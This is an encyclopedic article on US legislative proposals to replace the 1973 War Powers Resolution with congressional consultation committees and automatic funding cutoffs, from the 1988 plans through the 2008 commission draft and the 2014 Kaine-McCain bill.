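# Proposals to replace the War Powers Resolution with consultation committees and funding cutoffs

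## The 1973 law and the first plans for a consulting group

The War Powers Resolution, a United States law passed in 1973, requires the president to consult Congress before sending troops into combat, report to Congress within 48 hours of sending them, and withdraw them after 60 to 90 days unless Congress has approved the fighting. Under the Constitution, Congress declares war and raises the armed forces, and the president commands them. Few people dispute that a president may repel an attack on the country without approval. People have long disagreed about whether he may start a fight abroad on his own, and practice has not settled the question. Congress has declared war in five conflicts, while *A Functional Distribution of War Powers* (Fleischman, 2010) gives a count of at least 125 occasions on which the country sent or kept troops in hostilities abroad.

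Members of Congress began drafting changes to the War Powers Resolution within a few years of its passage. Their plans repeatedly include two devices. One is a consultation committee, a small standing group of congressional leaders whom the president must consult. The other is an automatic funding cutoff, a standing ban on spending for any military action that Congress has not authorized by a fixed day. Both respond to the problem that an executive can act in hours and a legislature usually cannot. The same problem would arise outside war if a government had to decide overnight whether to halt the training of a very capable AI system.

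### How the law works

The War Powers Resolution came out of the Vietnam War. In 1969 the Senate passed a non-binding resolution stating that troops could fight on foreign soil only under a treaty, a statute or a specific resolution of both houses. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee later complained that this had been "ignored", and President Nixon's move into Cambodia in 1970 was the initial impetus for a binding law, according to the Justice Department's *Legal Assessment of the War Powers Resolution* (2022). Nixon vetoed the bill, and Congress overrode the veto on 7 November 1973.

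The law first requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before he sends forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are imminent, and to keep consulting while they stay. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2019), the House committee behind this wording held that telling members about a decision is not consulting them. In the committee's view, the decision must still be open, and the president must take part in person and ask for their advice. The House bill required him to consult the leadership and the relevant committees, but House and Senate negotiators replaced that with looser wording to give him more flexibility. The law therefore requires him to consult "Congress", a body of 535 people, without specifying which members.

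The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into actual or imminent hostilities. He must also report sending combat-equipped troops into a foreign country, or substantially enlarging such a force already there, even if there is no fighting, but only a report of actual or imminent hostilities starts the 60-day clock.

The president must end the action within 60 days of the date that report arrives or was due, whichever is earlier, unless Congress has declared war, authorized the action, or extended the period by law. The deadline also does not apply if an armed attack physically prevents Congress from meeting. The president can take 30 more days if he certifies that the safety of the troops requires it while he is withdrawing them. To keep an authorization from dying in committee, Congress gave it expedited procedures, which force a measure to a vote. The committee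 in the first house must send a bill to the floor at least 24 days before the deadline, the committee in the second house must do so at least 14 days before it, and each house must then vote within three days. Either house can vote to set this timetable aside.

Congress could also order the troops out at any time by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass and which does not need the president's approval. A joint resolution goes to the president and becomes law if he signs it or if two-thirds of each house override his veto. Congress chose a concurrent resolution so that simple majorities could stop a war that the president wanted to continue.

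### Why reformers call it a failure

That choice lasted ten years, until the Supreme Court decided *INS v. Chadha* in June 1983. The Court struck down a provision of immigration law that let a single house of Congress overrule the executive, holding that a measure with this kind of legal effect must pass both houses and go to the president. Two weeks later it affirmed a ruling against a two-house version of such a provision in another statute. A few law professors still argue that war powers are a special case, because Congress here is not taking back a power it had delegated. But Congress has mostly acted as if *Chadha* settled the matter. When the House passed a concurrent resolution in 1993 directing President Clinton to leave Somalia, the resolution's sponsor and the Speaker both considered it non-binding.

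Congress addressed this gap later in 1983 with a separate law that expedites joint resolutions for withdrawal, but only in the Senate. The president can veto a joint resolution, and if every member votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives are enough to sustain the veto. The Senate first passed such a resolution under these rules in December 2018, concerning American support for the Saudi-led campaign in Yemen.

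The clock has a simpler defect: presidents do not file the report that starts it. Between 1975 and March 2017 they sent Congress 168 reports under the law, by the count of the Congressional Research Service, and exactly one cited the hostilities clause. It concerned the *Mayaguez*, a ship that Cambodian patrol boats had seized in May 1975, and by the time President Ford sent it the ship was free and the troops were leaving. (Howard Berman, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, claimed in 2009 that no president had ever filed a report under the law. He was wrong on the letter and close to right on the effect.)

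A president should not be able to avoid the clock by failing to report, since it also runs from the day a report was due. But someone has to establish that a report was due. Congress did so once, for the force in Lebanon, when it set 29 August 1983 by statute as the relevant date. Courts have generally not intervened. Representative Tom Campbell sued unsuccessfully in federal court over the 1999 Yugoslavia campaign, and judges have turned away most such suits on the ground that members of Congress lack standing, meaning they have not suffered the kind of personal injury that entitles someone to sue.

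The law does not define "hostilities". The House committee chose the word over "armed conflict" in 1973 because it was broader, and meant it to cover a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired. By 2018 the Defense Department was arguing almost the reverse about Yemen. It said its personnel were giving military and intelligence support but were not exchanging fire, so there were no hostilities and the law's clock had not started.

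The law's time limit would have critics on both sides even if it took effect. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser under President Reagan, asked how Congress could end a power that belongs to the president "by the mere passage of time". Executive officials add that an adversary can wait for the deadline. Representative Ron Paul, speaking at the same 2009 hearing as Berman, made the opposite complaint, that the law had in effect legalized war for 90 days.

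Some members of Congress have disputed reformers' claim that the law failed. They credit it with helping to get troops out of Grenada, holding the number of American advisers in El Salvador to 55, and prompting Congress to vote before the Gulf War of 1991. Nobody can check what presidents would have done without the law, but these claims do suggest that a deadline may have some effect on a president who denies that it binds him.

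### Four choices for any replacement

Any replacement for the law has to specify whom the president consults, what event triggers the duty, when Congress votes, and what happens if Congress does nothing. This last provision, the default rule, probably matters most, because a divided Congress often does nothing, and the same Congress with the same opinions can end a military action under one rule and let it continue under another. If the default is that the action must stop, the president needs majorities in both houses to continue it, so either house can end it by failing to act. If the default is that the action continues, the president's opponents need majorities in both houses to stop it, and then two-thirds of each to override a veto.

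The 1973 law requires military action to stop after a set period unless Congress authorizes it. But the clock hardly ever starts, so in practice the action has generally continued.

The later proposals have either a consultation committee or an automatic funding cutoff, but not both. The National War Powers Commission's draft act of 2008 and the Kaine-McCain bill of 2014 have the committee. The National Security Powers Act of 2021 has the cutoff, which Senator Murphy's office describes as applying after a set number of days without authorization. Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, the senior Republican on Berman's committee, recognized that the 2008 draft changed the default rule. In *The Role for Congress and the President in War* (2009), the House Foreign Affairs Committee's record of that hearing, she asked the draft's sponsors why they would let a deployment continue unless Congress disapproved. The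 split between the two devices is fairly recent, since two of the earlier proposals had both.

### The plans of 1988

The idea of a fixed consulting group grew out of arguments over what counted as consultation. On 14 April 1986 the White House summoned congressional leaders for 4 p.m. and informed them that American bombers had left Britain two hours earlier to strike Libya at about 7 p.m. Senator Richard Lugar, who attended, described the meeting 23 years later at a hearing published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *War Powers in the 21st Century* (2010). He thought it acceptable, given the need for secrecy and the chance that President Reagan would have turned the planes round if the group had strongly objected. House Speaker Tip O'Neill told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that he expected to be informed, not consulted. Dante Fascell, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs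 Committee, wanted full consultation. In 1973 his committee had defined consultation as a president asking for advice while a decision was still open. The 1986 meeting met that standard only if Reagan was willing to recall the planes.

The index in GovInfo's *War Powers Act* records that a bill to establish a consultation group was before the Senate by 8 May 1986. The larger effort came two years later, after Reagan had ordered the Navy to protect Kuwaiti tankers sailing under the American flag during the war between Iran and Iraq. Berman recalled that members could never quite get the administration to admit that these warships were in hostilities. He worked with Fascell and Lee Hamilton to write H.J.Res. 675, which would have required the president to consult a permanent group made up of the congressional leadership and some members chosen by the party caucuses in each house. It would also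 have invited him to seek authorization before he acted. Berman thought a fixed group took away the administration's excuse that consulting was unnecessary or unwise. That is plausible as far as it goes, because a president would find it harder to count a call to any member of Congress as consultation if a statute specified whom he had to consult. The caucus seats were unusual because they would have let in members who held no leadership post.

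The Senate plan, S.J.Res. 323, had more influential sponsors. Robert Byrd, the majority leader, introduced it with Sam Nunn, John Warner and George Mitchell on 19 May 1988 as the War Powers Resolution Amendments of 1988. A declassified CIA memo, *New War Powers Act* (1988), includes a copy of its first page. Under the plan, the president would regularly consult six congressional leaders: the majority and minority leaders of both houses, the Speaker of the House, and the president pro tempore of the Senate, a largely ceremonial office that by custom goes to the longest-serving senator of the majority party. If a majority of the six asked, he would have to consult a permanent group of 18, made up of the six and the senior member from each party on the foreign relations, armed services and intelligence committees of both houses.

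A party that controls both houses holds four of the inner core's six seats, the majority needed to call in the other 12 members. In 1988, that would have let Democrats summon the full group against a Republican president. If the president's party had controlled both houses, the two minority leaders could not have summoned the full group without votes from that party.

Besides consulting with the president, the group could determine that he should have reported a deployment, so he could no longer keep the procedure from starting. It could also introduce a joint resolution to authorize the action or end it, with a guaranteed vote. In return, the sponsors gave up the automatic deadline for withdrawal. Under their plan, troops would stay unless Congress voted to recall them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Leaders Move to Amend War Powers Act*. Byrd called the existing law unworkable,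 saying it was written in reaction to Vietnam without hijackings and terrorism in mind. Nunn argued that a known deadline let foreign governments and terrorist groups influence American debate: "It means the jerks can jerk us around."

S.J.Res. 323 also contained a spending ban, which the Congressional Research Service describes as covering any use of force that violated the War Powers Resolution or laws passed under it, except for the cost of withdrawal. A July 1977 Senate committee print had included the same idea, and Senators Cranston, Eagleton and Stennis had offered it as an amendment in 1983. Such a ban applies only after a violation, and with the 60-day limit gone, the main violation left would be a president's defiance of a withdrawal law that Congress had already passed, probably over his veto. The ban in the Senate plan would therefore have penalized disobedience rather than cut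 off money automatically. Skeptics also objected more generally that Congress could always refuse money but rarely wanted to once troops were in the field.

Neither plan became law. The Senate sent its bill to the Foreign Relations Committee, where a special subcommittee held nine days of hearings between 13 July and 29 September 1988. The committee's *The War Power After 200 Years* (1989) is the record of those hearings. When they ended, the Congress had only three months left, and bills that have not passed by the end of a Congress lapse. The reformers were also divided. Fascell, whom Berman counted as a partner in the House plan, testified on the first day. The Congressional Research Service cites him for the views that the 1973 law was basically sound and that Congress could designate a consulting group without amending it. If the most senior supporter of a group thought that no new law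 was needed, there was probably little urgency to pass one.

Hamilton took up the simpler version after he became chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. His H.R. 3405, of October 1993, would have created a Standing Consultative Group, with members appointed by the Speaker and the Senate majority leader after consulting the minority leaders. The group would have included members of the appropriations committees, which write the spending bills, as well as members of the usual three committees. The bill aimed to improve contact between the branches and did not depend on any change to the clock. It did not become law, and Hamilton later served on the commission that produced the 2008 draft.

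### Biden's Use of Force Act

Joseph Biden, then a senator from Delaware, outlined a "joint decision" solution with John Ritch in a law journal article in the late 1980s. On 15 March 1995 he introduced the *Use of Force Act*, which combined the proposed mechanisms in a single bill and would have repealed the War Powers Resolution.

Biden's proposal opens by conceding the president much more authority than the 1973 law recognizes. Without a vote of Congress, he could use force to repel an attack, to meet an emergency that endangered the country's supreme interests and left no time for a vote, to rescue Americans in imminent danger, to forestall or punish terrorism against them, and to protect free passage at sea and in the air. An unusual clause tied these powers to the proposal's limits. If a court struck down the reporting rule, the time limit or the spending ban, the list of authorities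 would fall as well, so a president who challenged the limits in court would risk losing his new powers.

The bill also replaced "hostilities" with a two-part test. First, troops had to be entering a foreign country, substantially reinforcing a presence there or taking on a new mission abroad. Second, they had to be deterring an identified threat, suffering or inflicting casualties, or running a substantial risk of either. A tanker escort under fire would have met this test without any argument over the meaning of "hostilities".

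Biden's Congressional Leadership Group drew its members from the same 18 offices as the Senate plan of 1988, but had no inner core. The president had to meet the group at least every four months, and the secretary of state, the secretary of defense and the director of central intelligence had to meet their own committees every two. One purpose of these regular meetings was to discuss places where force might become necessary before a crisis arose. The duty to consult was weakest when a decision had to be made within hours. The president had to seek Congress's advice before any use of force unless an emergency left no time to do so, and the wording was only that he "should" attend when the group asked for an urgent meeting.

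Biden kept the 60-day limit, counted from the day the report was due, but changed the effect of congressional inaction. The president could go past 60 days if Congress had authorized the action, or if he had asked for an authorization and the two houses had not both voted on it despite the expedited procedures. If he never asked, he had to stop. This is a cleverer default rule than one under which inaction always ends the action or always permits it. It answers the standing objection that congressional inaction can force a president to end a war, and it still penalizes a president who avoids Congress. On a literal reading, though, a defeat in one house would not end the action as long as the other house avoided a vote. The third exception was wider. The president could go past the limit by certifying that an emergency threatened the supreme national interests of the United States, without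 a vote of Congress to confirm it.

Biden's bill barred spending under any law on a use of force inconsistent with the act. The ban applied, without a further vote, to any action that had run past its 60 days and met none of the three conditions. This was in effect an automatic funding cutoff, and the same bill included a consulting group. The bill also gave the concurrent resolution a use after *Chadha*. Both houses could use one to find that the president had broken the limit or abused the emergency certificate. The finding barred either house from taking up a bill to fund the operation, but did not command the president to do anything. Because it governed only Congress's own proceedings, it avoided the problem that made the 1973 version unworkable. Thirty percent of the members of a house could force a vote on such a resolution, so a minority party did not depend on the leadership to get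 one.

Any member of Congress could also sue over a violation, before a three-judge court with a direct appeal to the Supreme Court. Judges could not dismiss the case as a political matter unless Article III of the Constitution required it. That exception may have made the rule ineffective, because standing, the ground on which judges had been dismissing members' suits, is itself an Article III doctrine. Biden's second version, the U.S. Senate's *Use of Force Act* (1998), allowed members to sue only over whether the president had failed to file a report on time, and dropped a set of principles on necessity and proportionality. It kept the consulting group, the 60-day period and the spending ban.

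According to The Intercept's *1995* (2021), the bill "did not gain momentum". The second version did no better, and the timing was poor. Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, had introduced a bill in January 1995 to repeal the 1973 law, and in June the House narrowly defeated an amendment to strip out the law's central provisions, by 217 to 201. Members who wanted to free the president from a deadline had no reason to support a bill that enforced one with a spending ban. Their opponents could keep the existing law and did not need to give presidents five new grounds for acting alone.

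James Baker, the former secretary of state who co-chaired the 2008 commission, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 2009 that earlier plans had not got very far, typically because most of them sided too heavily with either the president or Congress. Baker was recommending his own draft at the time, and his explanation fits some of the earlier plans better than others. Byrd and Nunn's plan favored the president if Congress did not act, and Biden's gave Congress control over funding and recourse to the courts. But Hamilton's 1993 plan for a consulting group also failed, although it favored neither side.

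## The National War Powers Commission's act of 2008

The draft Baker was recommending came from the National War Powers Commission, a private group. The Miller Center, a public affairs institute at the University of Virginia, set it up in February 2007 and asked Baker and Warren Christopher, a secretary of state under Bill Clinton, to lead it. The commission had six Democrats and six Republicans. According to the University of Virginia, they included Hamilton, the former attorney general Edwin Meese, the former appeals judge Abner Mikva and the former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft. The commission met seven times over 13 months, interviewed more than 40 witnesses, and published a unanimous report on 8 July 2008.

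Baker told Congress that there was something good about a solution that both Mikva and Meese could support. Agreement was easier because the members took no position on the main dispute, which was whether a president may start a war without Congress. Explaining why, Christopher told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 28 April 2009 that nobody had won that argument in 200 years and that only a constitutional amendment or a decisive Supreme Court ruling could end it. The commission wanted a procedure that people on both sides could follow while still disagreeing. Under its draft, a president who consulted Congress would not be conceding that he had to, and Congress would not be conceding that consultation was enough. The commission also gave the courts no explicit role, mainly to avoid measures that would attract widespread constitutional criticism.

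The commission's members wrote a complete statute instead of a list of recommendations because they thought it would be more useful in practice. They called it the War Powers Consultation Act of 2009 because they hoped the next president and Congress would enact it in the new administration's first 100 days. It would repeal the War Powers Resolution. Warner (2008), in *The War Powers Consultation Act of 2009*, recommended the draft to the Senate three weeks after its release. He had been the only Republican sponsor of the Senate's consulting-group plan of 1988.

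### Whom the president would consult

The draft creates a Joint Congressional Consultation Committee of 20 members, who all serve because of other offices they hold in Congress. Fisher (2009), in *The Baker-Christopher War Powers Commission*, lists them as the Speaker of the House, the majority leader of the Senate, the minority leaders of both houses, and the chairman and senior minority member of eight committees. These include the foreign affairs, armed services and intelligence committees of each house.

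Christopher thought that presidents had sometimes consulted the members most likely to agree with them, and a list of offices would prevent that. The list also pairs every majority seat with a minority seat, so each party would hold ten of the 20 seats, whichever party controlled each house. Under the 1988 plan, a party that controlled both houses would have held ten of 18.

The even split matters less than it would on an ordinary committee, because the group makes no decisions that bind the president. Hamilton told the senators that its sole purpose was to consult with the president about going to war. It could not authorize spending, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee would keep the lead on any resolution for or against a conflict.

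Christopher said the commission meant consultation to be "an opportunity for a timely exchange of views, and not mere notification". This is less exact than the House committee's 1973 standard, but the draft also requires reports that would make it harder to pass off an empty meeting as consultation. Before ordering troops into a conflict, the president must give the committee a classified report on why he needs to fight, what he wants to achieve, and how large and long he expects the conflict to be. He must keep consulting while it lasts, and once a year he must send a list of all significant armed conflicts and other operations. The draft encourages but does not require him to meet the committee regularly on other important matters of foreign policy and security. He cannot use a treaty obligation to avoid any of these duties.

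The committee would have a permanent staff from both parties, with access to all relevant intelligence. Christopher hoped that this staff would let members investigate a president's request thoroughly without relying on the White House's National Security Council for information. The staff was among the parts of the draft that senators liked least. John Kerry, who chaired the April hearing, asked whether the committee could do without a permanent staff. Lugar wondered how its work would fit with that of the existing committee staffs, and Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican, feared that it would make the existing committees even less relevant. Corker suggested using staff from those committees instead. Baker and Hamilton both replied that Congress could arrange the staffing as it liked.

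This was a larger concession than either man suggested. Members who hear the president's case in a closed meeting cannot easily test it unless somebody has already examined the intelligence for them. Existing staff could do that work only if the administration gave them the access that the draft promised the new staff.

### The one-week trigger and its exceptions

The president must consult the committee before he orders troops into a "significant armed conflict". The draft defines this as a combat operation that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. Consultation must also come before Congress declares or authorizes a war. Hamilton told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 5 March 2009 that the commission had spent a great deal of time on the definition and had settled on duration as the test.

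Counting a week is easier than defining "hostilities," but the test ignores the size of an operation. When Kerry asked whether the definition depended on an operation's duration or its scale, Baker answered that it was more a matter of time, as long as the operation involved combat and not just preparation for it. The definition would therefore cover a ten-day skirmish but not a single night of heavy bombing. Christopher responded that almost any significant action would last at least seven days.

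The duty to consult beforehand depends on how long the president himself expects an operation to last, so he need not consult anyone before a campaign he plans to finish in five days. If the campaign ran past the seventh day, the committee would become involved while troops were already fighting. In written answers to Senator Russell Feingold, Christopher conceded that a cynic might expect presidents to deliberately underestimate the length of an operation. But he argued that any law on war powers must assume some good faith, and that Congress always has political means of dealing with a president who shows none.

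The draft also exempts operations with any of seven purposes:

- repelling attacks, or preventing imminent attacks, on the United States, its territories, embassies, consulates or forces abroad
- limited reprisals against terrorists or states that sponsor terrorism
- humanitarian missions after natural disasters
- investigating or preventing crime abroad
- covert operations
- training exercises
- protecting or rescuing American citizens, soldiers or diplomats abroad

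Fisher objected most to the exemptions for reprisals and covert operations. He argued that the president alone would decide whether an attack on a state sponsor of terrorism was "limited" or a "reprisal". The State Department's list of such states then consisted of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

Section 4(B) restricts all seven exceptions. If an exempt operation becomes a significant armed conflict by lasting more than seven days, the president must start consulting and Congress must vote, as with any other such conflict. Baker gave the example of Vietnam, where training operations grew into combat. He said the draft's exception for training would have ended once the combat had lasted more than a week.

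A misprint caused confusion about this clause at the House hearing. The committee's printed version of the draft put the definitions in section 9, but the clause that limits the exceptions still referred to section 3. Ros-Lehtinen read out the exceptions and pointed out that nothing on her page subjected them to a seven-day limit. Christopher directed her to a section number that did not match her copy, then apologized when he realized that they had different texts. He gave the corrected references later in the hearing, and Berman summarized the rule as "Consultation trumps exceptions after 7 days."

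The correction fixed the numbering, but the clause remains awkward. Under the draft, a significant armed conflict "shall not include" an operation for one of the seven purposes, so on a strict reading an exempt operation could never become a significant armed conflict. The clause makes sense only if the reader applies the one-week test and disregards the exceptions, as Christopher did. Ros-Lehtinen still thought the exceptions were as open to dispute as the wording of the 1973 law.

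Baker gave different answers about covert operations. He told the House committee that the draft exempted them completely, because other laws governed them. In April he told the senators that they were exempt unless they turned into combat lasting more than seven days. The second answer fits the draft better, since section 4(B) applies to every exempt operation.

Corker raised the harder case of the American drone campaign then under way in Pakistan, in which each missile strike was brief but the strikes had gone on for a long time. Baker said that such operations could continue without consultation until they became a continuing combat operation of more than seven days. Christopher suggested that the law Congress had passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 might already authorize them, and called the matter a very difficult problem of definition. Neither man settled whether a series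 of strikes counted as one operation or many. If each strike counted separately, a president could run a bombing campaign for years without passing the seven-day limit.

Even when a conflict plainly qualifies, the president may delay consultation until three days after the fighting starts if secrecy or "other emergent circumstances" prevent it earlier. Christopher Smith, a New Jersey Republican, worried that a president would treat everything as secret. Baker replied that a president acting in bad faith could do so "for 3 days but no more than that." Corker observed, and Baker agreed, that the safety of troops would always be a reason for secrecy, so the committee would often hear of an operation after it had begun, when it was hard to undo. Nobody would review a president's decision to delay, even though the commission's main aim was consultation before a war.

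Berman tested the time limits with a hypothetical strike on another country's nuclear installations to stop it from developing a weapon. He said the strike might take less than a week but could lead to a much longer conflict. Christopher told him to measure the case against the statute and guessed that the operation would probably last more than seven days. He did not address Berman's case, in which the president expects to finish within the week. Under the draft, that president could bomb without consulting the committee. If the other country fought back and combat continued past the seventh day, the president would then have to consult. The members could advise him on how to conduct or end the war, but he would already have decided to attack.

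### The votes

Besides requiring the president to consult, the draft requires Congress to take a public position by voting on a concurrent resolution of approval, unless it has already declared war or authorized the conflict. Kerry liked this part best because he thought Congress had avoided its responsibility during Vietnam, when it would neither cut off the money nor declare war, and that the draft would make such avoidance difficult.

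Baker and Christopher told both committees that the vote would take place within 30 days, and the commission's summary gives the same figure. Fisher read the draft differently. He thought 30 days must first pass without an authorization. The consultation committee would then introduce the resolution, and Congress would have seven days to report it from committee and five to act on the floor. Fisher could not tell whether those 12 days covered Congress as a whole or each house in turn, so the final vote would come between 42 and 54 days after the fighting started. If he was right, Congress might not finish voting until shortly before the 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution, which the commission wanted to repeal.

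Fisher thought it odd that the commission relied on a concurrent resolution after criticizing the 1973 law for doing the same. *Chadha* does not rule out this use, however, because a vote of approval does not order anyone to do anything. Fisher's stronger objection was that the resolution would have no legal meaning. Winning the vote would give a president evidence of political support but not authorization.

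If either house defeats the resolution of approval, any member may introduce a joint resolution of disapproval, which must come to a vote within five days. If both houses passed it, the president would almost certainly veto it.

Under the commission's draft, a war could continue even if most of Congress opposed it, because the president can veto a resolution of disapproval and an override takes two-thirds of each house. If every member votes, that is 290 representatives and 67 senators. The veto would therefore stand if the House voted 289 to 146 to override it, even if all 100 senators opposed the war. It would also stand if 34 senators, about 6 percent of Congress, supported the president against the other 66 and all 435 representatives. A president with a majority in either house would not need the veto, since a resolution of disapproval must pass both.

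Votes from 1999 show how the procedure might have worked. Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, reminded the House committee that during the campaign against Yugoslavia the House had split 213 to 213 on authorizing the operation, which defeated the measure. The House had also rejected a declaration of war and a proposal to order the troops out, and then both houses had voted to fund the campaign. Under the commission's draft, the tie would have counted as a failure to approve. The vote against withdrawal suggests that a resolution of disapproval would also have failed, and that the campaign would have continued much as it did. Rohrabacher concluded that Congress did not need a new law, because it had not shown the courage to use the powers it already had.

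After a veto, Congress could still turn to its own rules. Christopher gave the example of a rule under which a member could object to any military appropriation once both houses had disapproved of a war. The commission described a narrower version that would put new money for that war out of order. Such a rule needs no presidential signature. Biden's bill includes a similar rule, but the commission left each Congress to decide whether to adopt one, so its draft has no automatic funding cutoff. David Scott, a Georgia Democrat, asked why Congress should pass a resolution of disapproval when it could simply refuse the money. Christopher answered that the resolution would first show the public that Congress had disapproved, and Hamilton added that spending bills often take time to reach a vote.

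The commission openly told presidents that the draft would appeal to them because it changed the default rule, so that congressional inaction would no longer mean disapproval or make them lawbreakers if they carried on. It also said that Congress "can hardly complain about the war effort" if it has a clear way to vote and fails to use it. Hamilton expected Congress to support the president in almost every case he could imagine, and thought the vote would mostly give a war broader backing from the start.

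### Objections in Congress

Berman liked the idea of a formal consulting process but feared that it would replace votes by both houses, which he considered better. Presidents had asked for such votes before the Gulf War of 1991, the war in Afghanistan and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. A president who had met 20 congressional leaders, as the proposed act required, might feel less need to ask the other 515 members. Baker disagreed, saying that presidents came to Congress for political support and would still want it after consulting the committee.

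Feingold feared that the draft might limit access to intelligence to the 20 members of the consultation committee. Before the invasion of Iraq, he was a fairly junior member of the Foreign Relations Committee and did not sit on the Intelligence Committee, but he could still question CIA officials in a secure room. Their "rather tepid" tone helped persuade him that the case for war was weak. Hamilton replied that the draft would bring more members into the most sensitive discussions than took part at the time, and Kerry added that the ordinary committees could still hold their own inquiries. Feingold's experience supports his point about who should see the intelligence, but the draft did not forbid wider access, and the 1973 law did not guarantee it.

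Feingold's objection to the timing of the vote was harder to answer. Baker reassured him that a president would face a vote within 30 days. Feingold said a vote 30 days after the invasion of Iraq would have been "not too helpful." Baker conceded this but pointed out that both Presidents Bush had sought approval in advance anyway. Kerry supported the draft but thought it might need a separate rule for the invasion of a country, which is easy to distinguish from most of the 200 or so smaller uses of force.

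Ron Paul rejected the draft. He agreed that Congress should repeal the 1973 law but wanted nothing in its place. He said that the Constitution gave Congress the decision on war, and that the draft would hand it to the president and a select group. He also worked out that a president could continue a war with the support of one-third of Congress. Baker told him that he was wrong, because members would have a right and a duty to vote, and those who lost would be "on the losing side." That did not answer Paul's point, because under the veto rule a president's opponents could win the vote in both houses and still be unable to stop the war. Paul's figure was if anything too high, since the worked example shows that one-third of a single house, plus one member, would be enough.

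Baker's better reply was that presidents already acted as they thought necessary and would continue to do so if Congress did nothing. The veto comes from the Constitution, not the draft, and since *Chadha* Congress had already needed two-thirds of each house to order troops home against a president's wishes. The draft would, however, remove the 60-day limit, under which Congress in principle does not need to pass anything to bring troops home.

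Several members wanted to know what would happen to a president who ignored the new law. Russ Carnahan, a Missouri Democrat, asked what means of enforcement it had that the old one lacked. Baker said that the penalty was diminished political support. He also doubted that judges would be any more willing to hear a lawsuit under the new law than under the old. Dan Burton, an Indiana Republican, suggested that the only real means of enforcement was public opinion, and Baker agreed. Baker also confirmed to Burton that a president determined to fight could do so over strong opposition in Congress, with his constitutional authority in no way impaired.

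He was less categorical with the senators. When Corker suggested that the draft was a sort of code of conduct without the effect of law, Baker insisted that it would be a statute like any other. He thought that a president who defied a resolution passed over his veto would run a serious political risk. These answers are compatible because a duty can be legally binding even if no court will enforce it, as is already true of the 1973 law. The commission was betting that presidents would be more willing to obey a clear duty to talk to 20 people than a duty to withdraw.

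### Fisher's critique and the commission's reply

Louis Fisher, a specialist in constitutional law at the Library of Congress, had spoken to the commission during its work. His critique, published in a personal capacity, starts with the question the commission had set aside. He denied that the Constitution was ambiguous about who could start a war. For 160 years, he argued, everyone had understood that the president could repel sudden attacks but only Congress could take the country from peace to war. Harry Truman broke with that understanding in 1950 by going to war in Korea without asking Congress. Fisher noted that, according to an appendix to the commission's own report, only one delegate in 1787 had proposed giving the president alone the power to start wars.

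In his view, the commission had mistaken disagreement for ambiguity. Scholars and judges also disagree about free speech, he wrote, but nobody concludes that the principle is too unclear to protect. By summarizing two schools of thought without judging between them, the commission had treated a weak argument as the equal of a strong one. If the president needs permission to start a war, the draft gives him a new power by requiring only that he consult, but if the question is truly open, it leaves his power unchanged and adds a duty to consult.

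Fisher also raises practical objections that do not depend on his historical argument. The 20 members would be less than 4 percent of Congress, they would meet in secret, and the president could ignore their advice. Executive officials would choose what to tell them and might forbid them to share it. Fisher feared that the group would come to resemble the Gang of Eight, the congressional leaders who receive the most restricted briefings. Don Wolfensberger, a former congressional staff member, made a related argument in Roll Call's *War Powers Proposal Gives the President Even More Authority* (2008). In a passage that Fisher quotes, Wolfensberger predicted that the president would have "both the incentive and justification" to deal only with the joint committee. Officials who now testify before several committees, often in public, could instead appear before one behind closed doors.

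Fisher also defended the congressional inaction that the commission wanted to discourage. He argued that a legislature that does nothing about a request for war has refused it, and that no rule obliges it to vote. He thought Congress should have ignored the request for an Iraq resolution in October 2002 and told the administration to send in weapons inspectors, instead of voting on poor information. This argument is strong when a president asks permission first, but weaker once he has started a war on his own, because congressional silence then doesn't stop the war unless a law gives it that effect.

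The commission answered such complaints by saying that a bill had to be acceptable to both branches. Hamilton told the House committee that if people saw the draft as tilting power toward either branch, "the bill is dead" and would never pass. Baker corrected him, saying that it might pass but would not become law, because the president would veto a bill that favored Congress. Members of the commission repeated the defense almost three years later in an article that the University of Virginia carried. They wrote that only the courts could decide which branch had the final authority, and that the commission had tried to encourage consultation and reduce unnecessary friction.

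The reply explains why the commission made its choices, but it does not show that the draft is balanced. A bill that a president would sign may well constrain him little, and Hamilton himself promoted the draft as giving the president more freedom in minor conflicts and emergencies. Two former House members, Democrat David Skaggs and Republican Mickey Edwards, also concluded that it favored the executive too much. Berman was unsure that it balanced the branches well enough but still called it "a real and substantial improvement" on the existing law.

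Much of this disagreement is about what to compare the draft with. Near the end of the March hearing, Berman asked whether people were measuring it "against what you believe or what the reality is". Fisher measured it against the Constitution as he understood it, and by that standard he had already condemned the 1973 law for letting presidents fight for up to 90 days without permission. Baker and Hamilton compared it with what presidents had done. On that view, Congress would give up a deadline that presidents had avoided and gain a named group for the president to consult, a staff and a guaranteed vote. Whether that is a good trade depends partly on how much the deadline influences presidents who deny that it binds them, and on how often they would consult before acting instead of relying on the allowances for secrecy and short operations.

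## The Kaine-McCain bill of 2014

The commission had hoped for a new law in the first 100 days of the Obama administration. Five years later, on 16 January 2014, Senators Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, John McCain, an Arizona Republican, and Angus King, an independent from Maine, introduced a revised version of its draft as S. 1939. The U.S. Senate's *War Powers Consultation Act of 2014* (2014) would repeal the 1973 law and create a consultation committee with the same 20 members the commission proposed. It keeps the draft's one-week trigger and seven exceptions, and it also takes no position on which branch may start a war.

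McCain based his case on two recent episodes, according to the Congressional Record (2014). In 2011 President Obama joined a NATO air campaign in Libya. Six months later American drones were still attacking targets there, but the administration claimed it had no obligations under the 1973 law because American forces were not in combat operations. McCain supported the campaign and thought this claim had turned members of Congress against it. In 2013 Obama asked Congress to authorize limited strikes on Syria, whose government had killed more than 1,400 people with chemical weapons. McCain thought Obama should have ordered the strikes himself, since they would probably have lasted only a few days.

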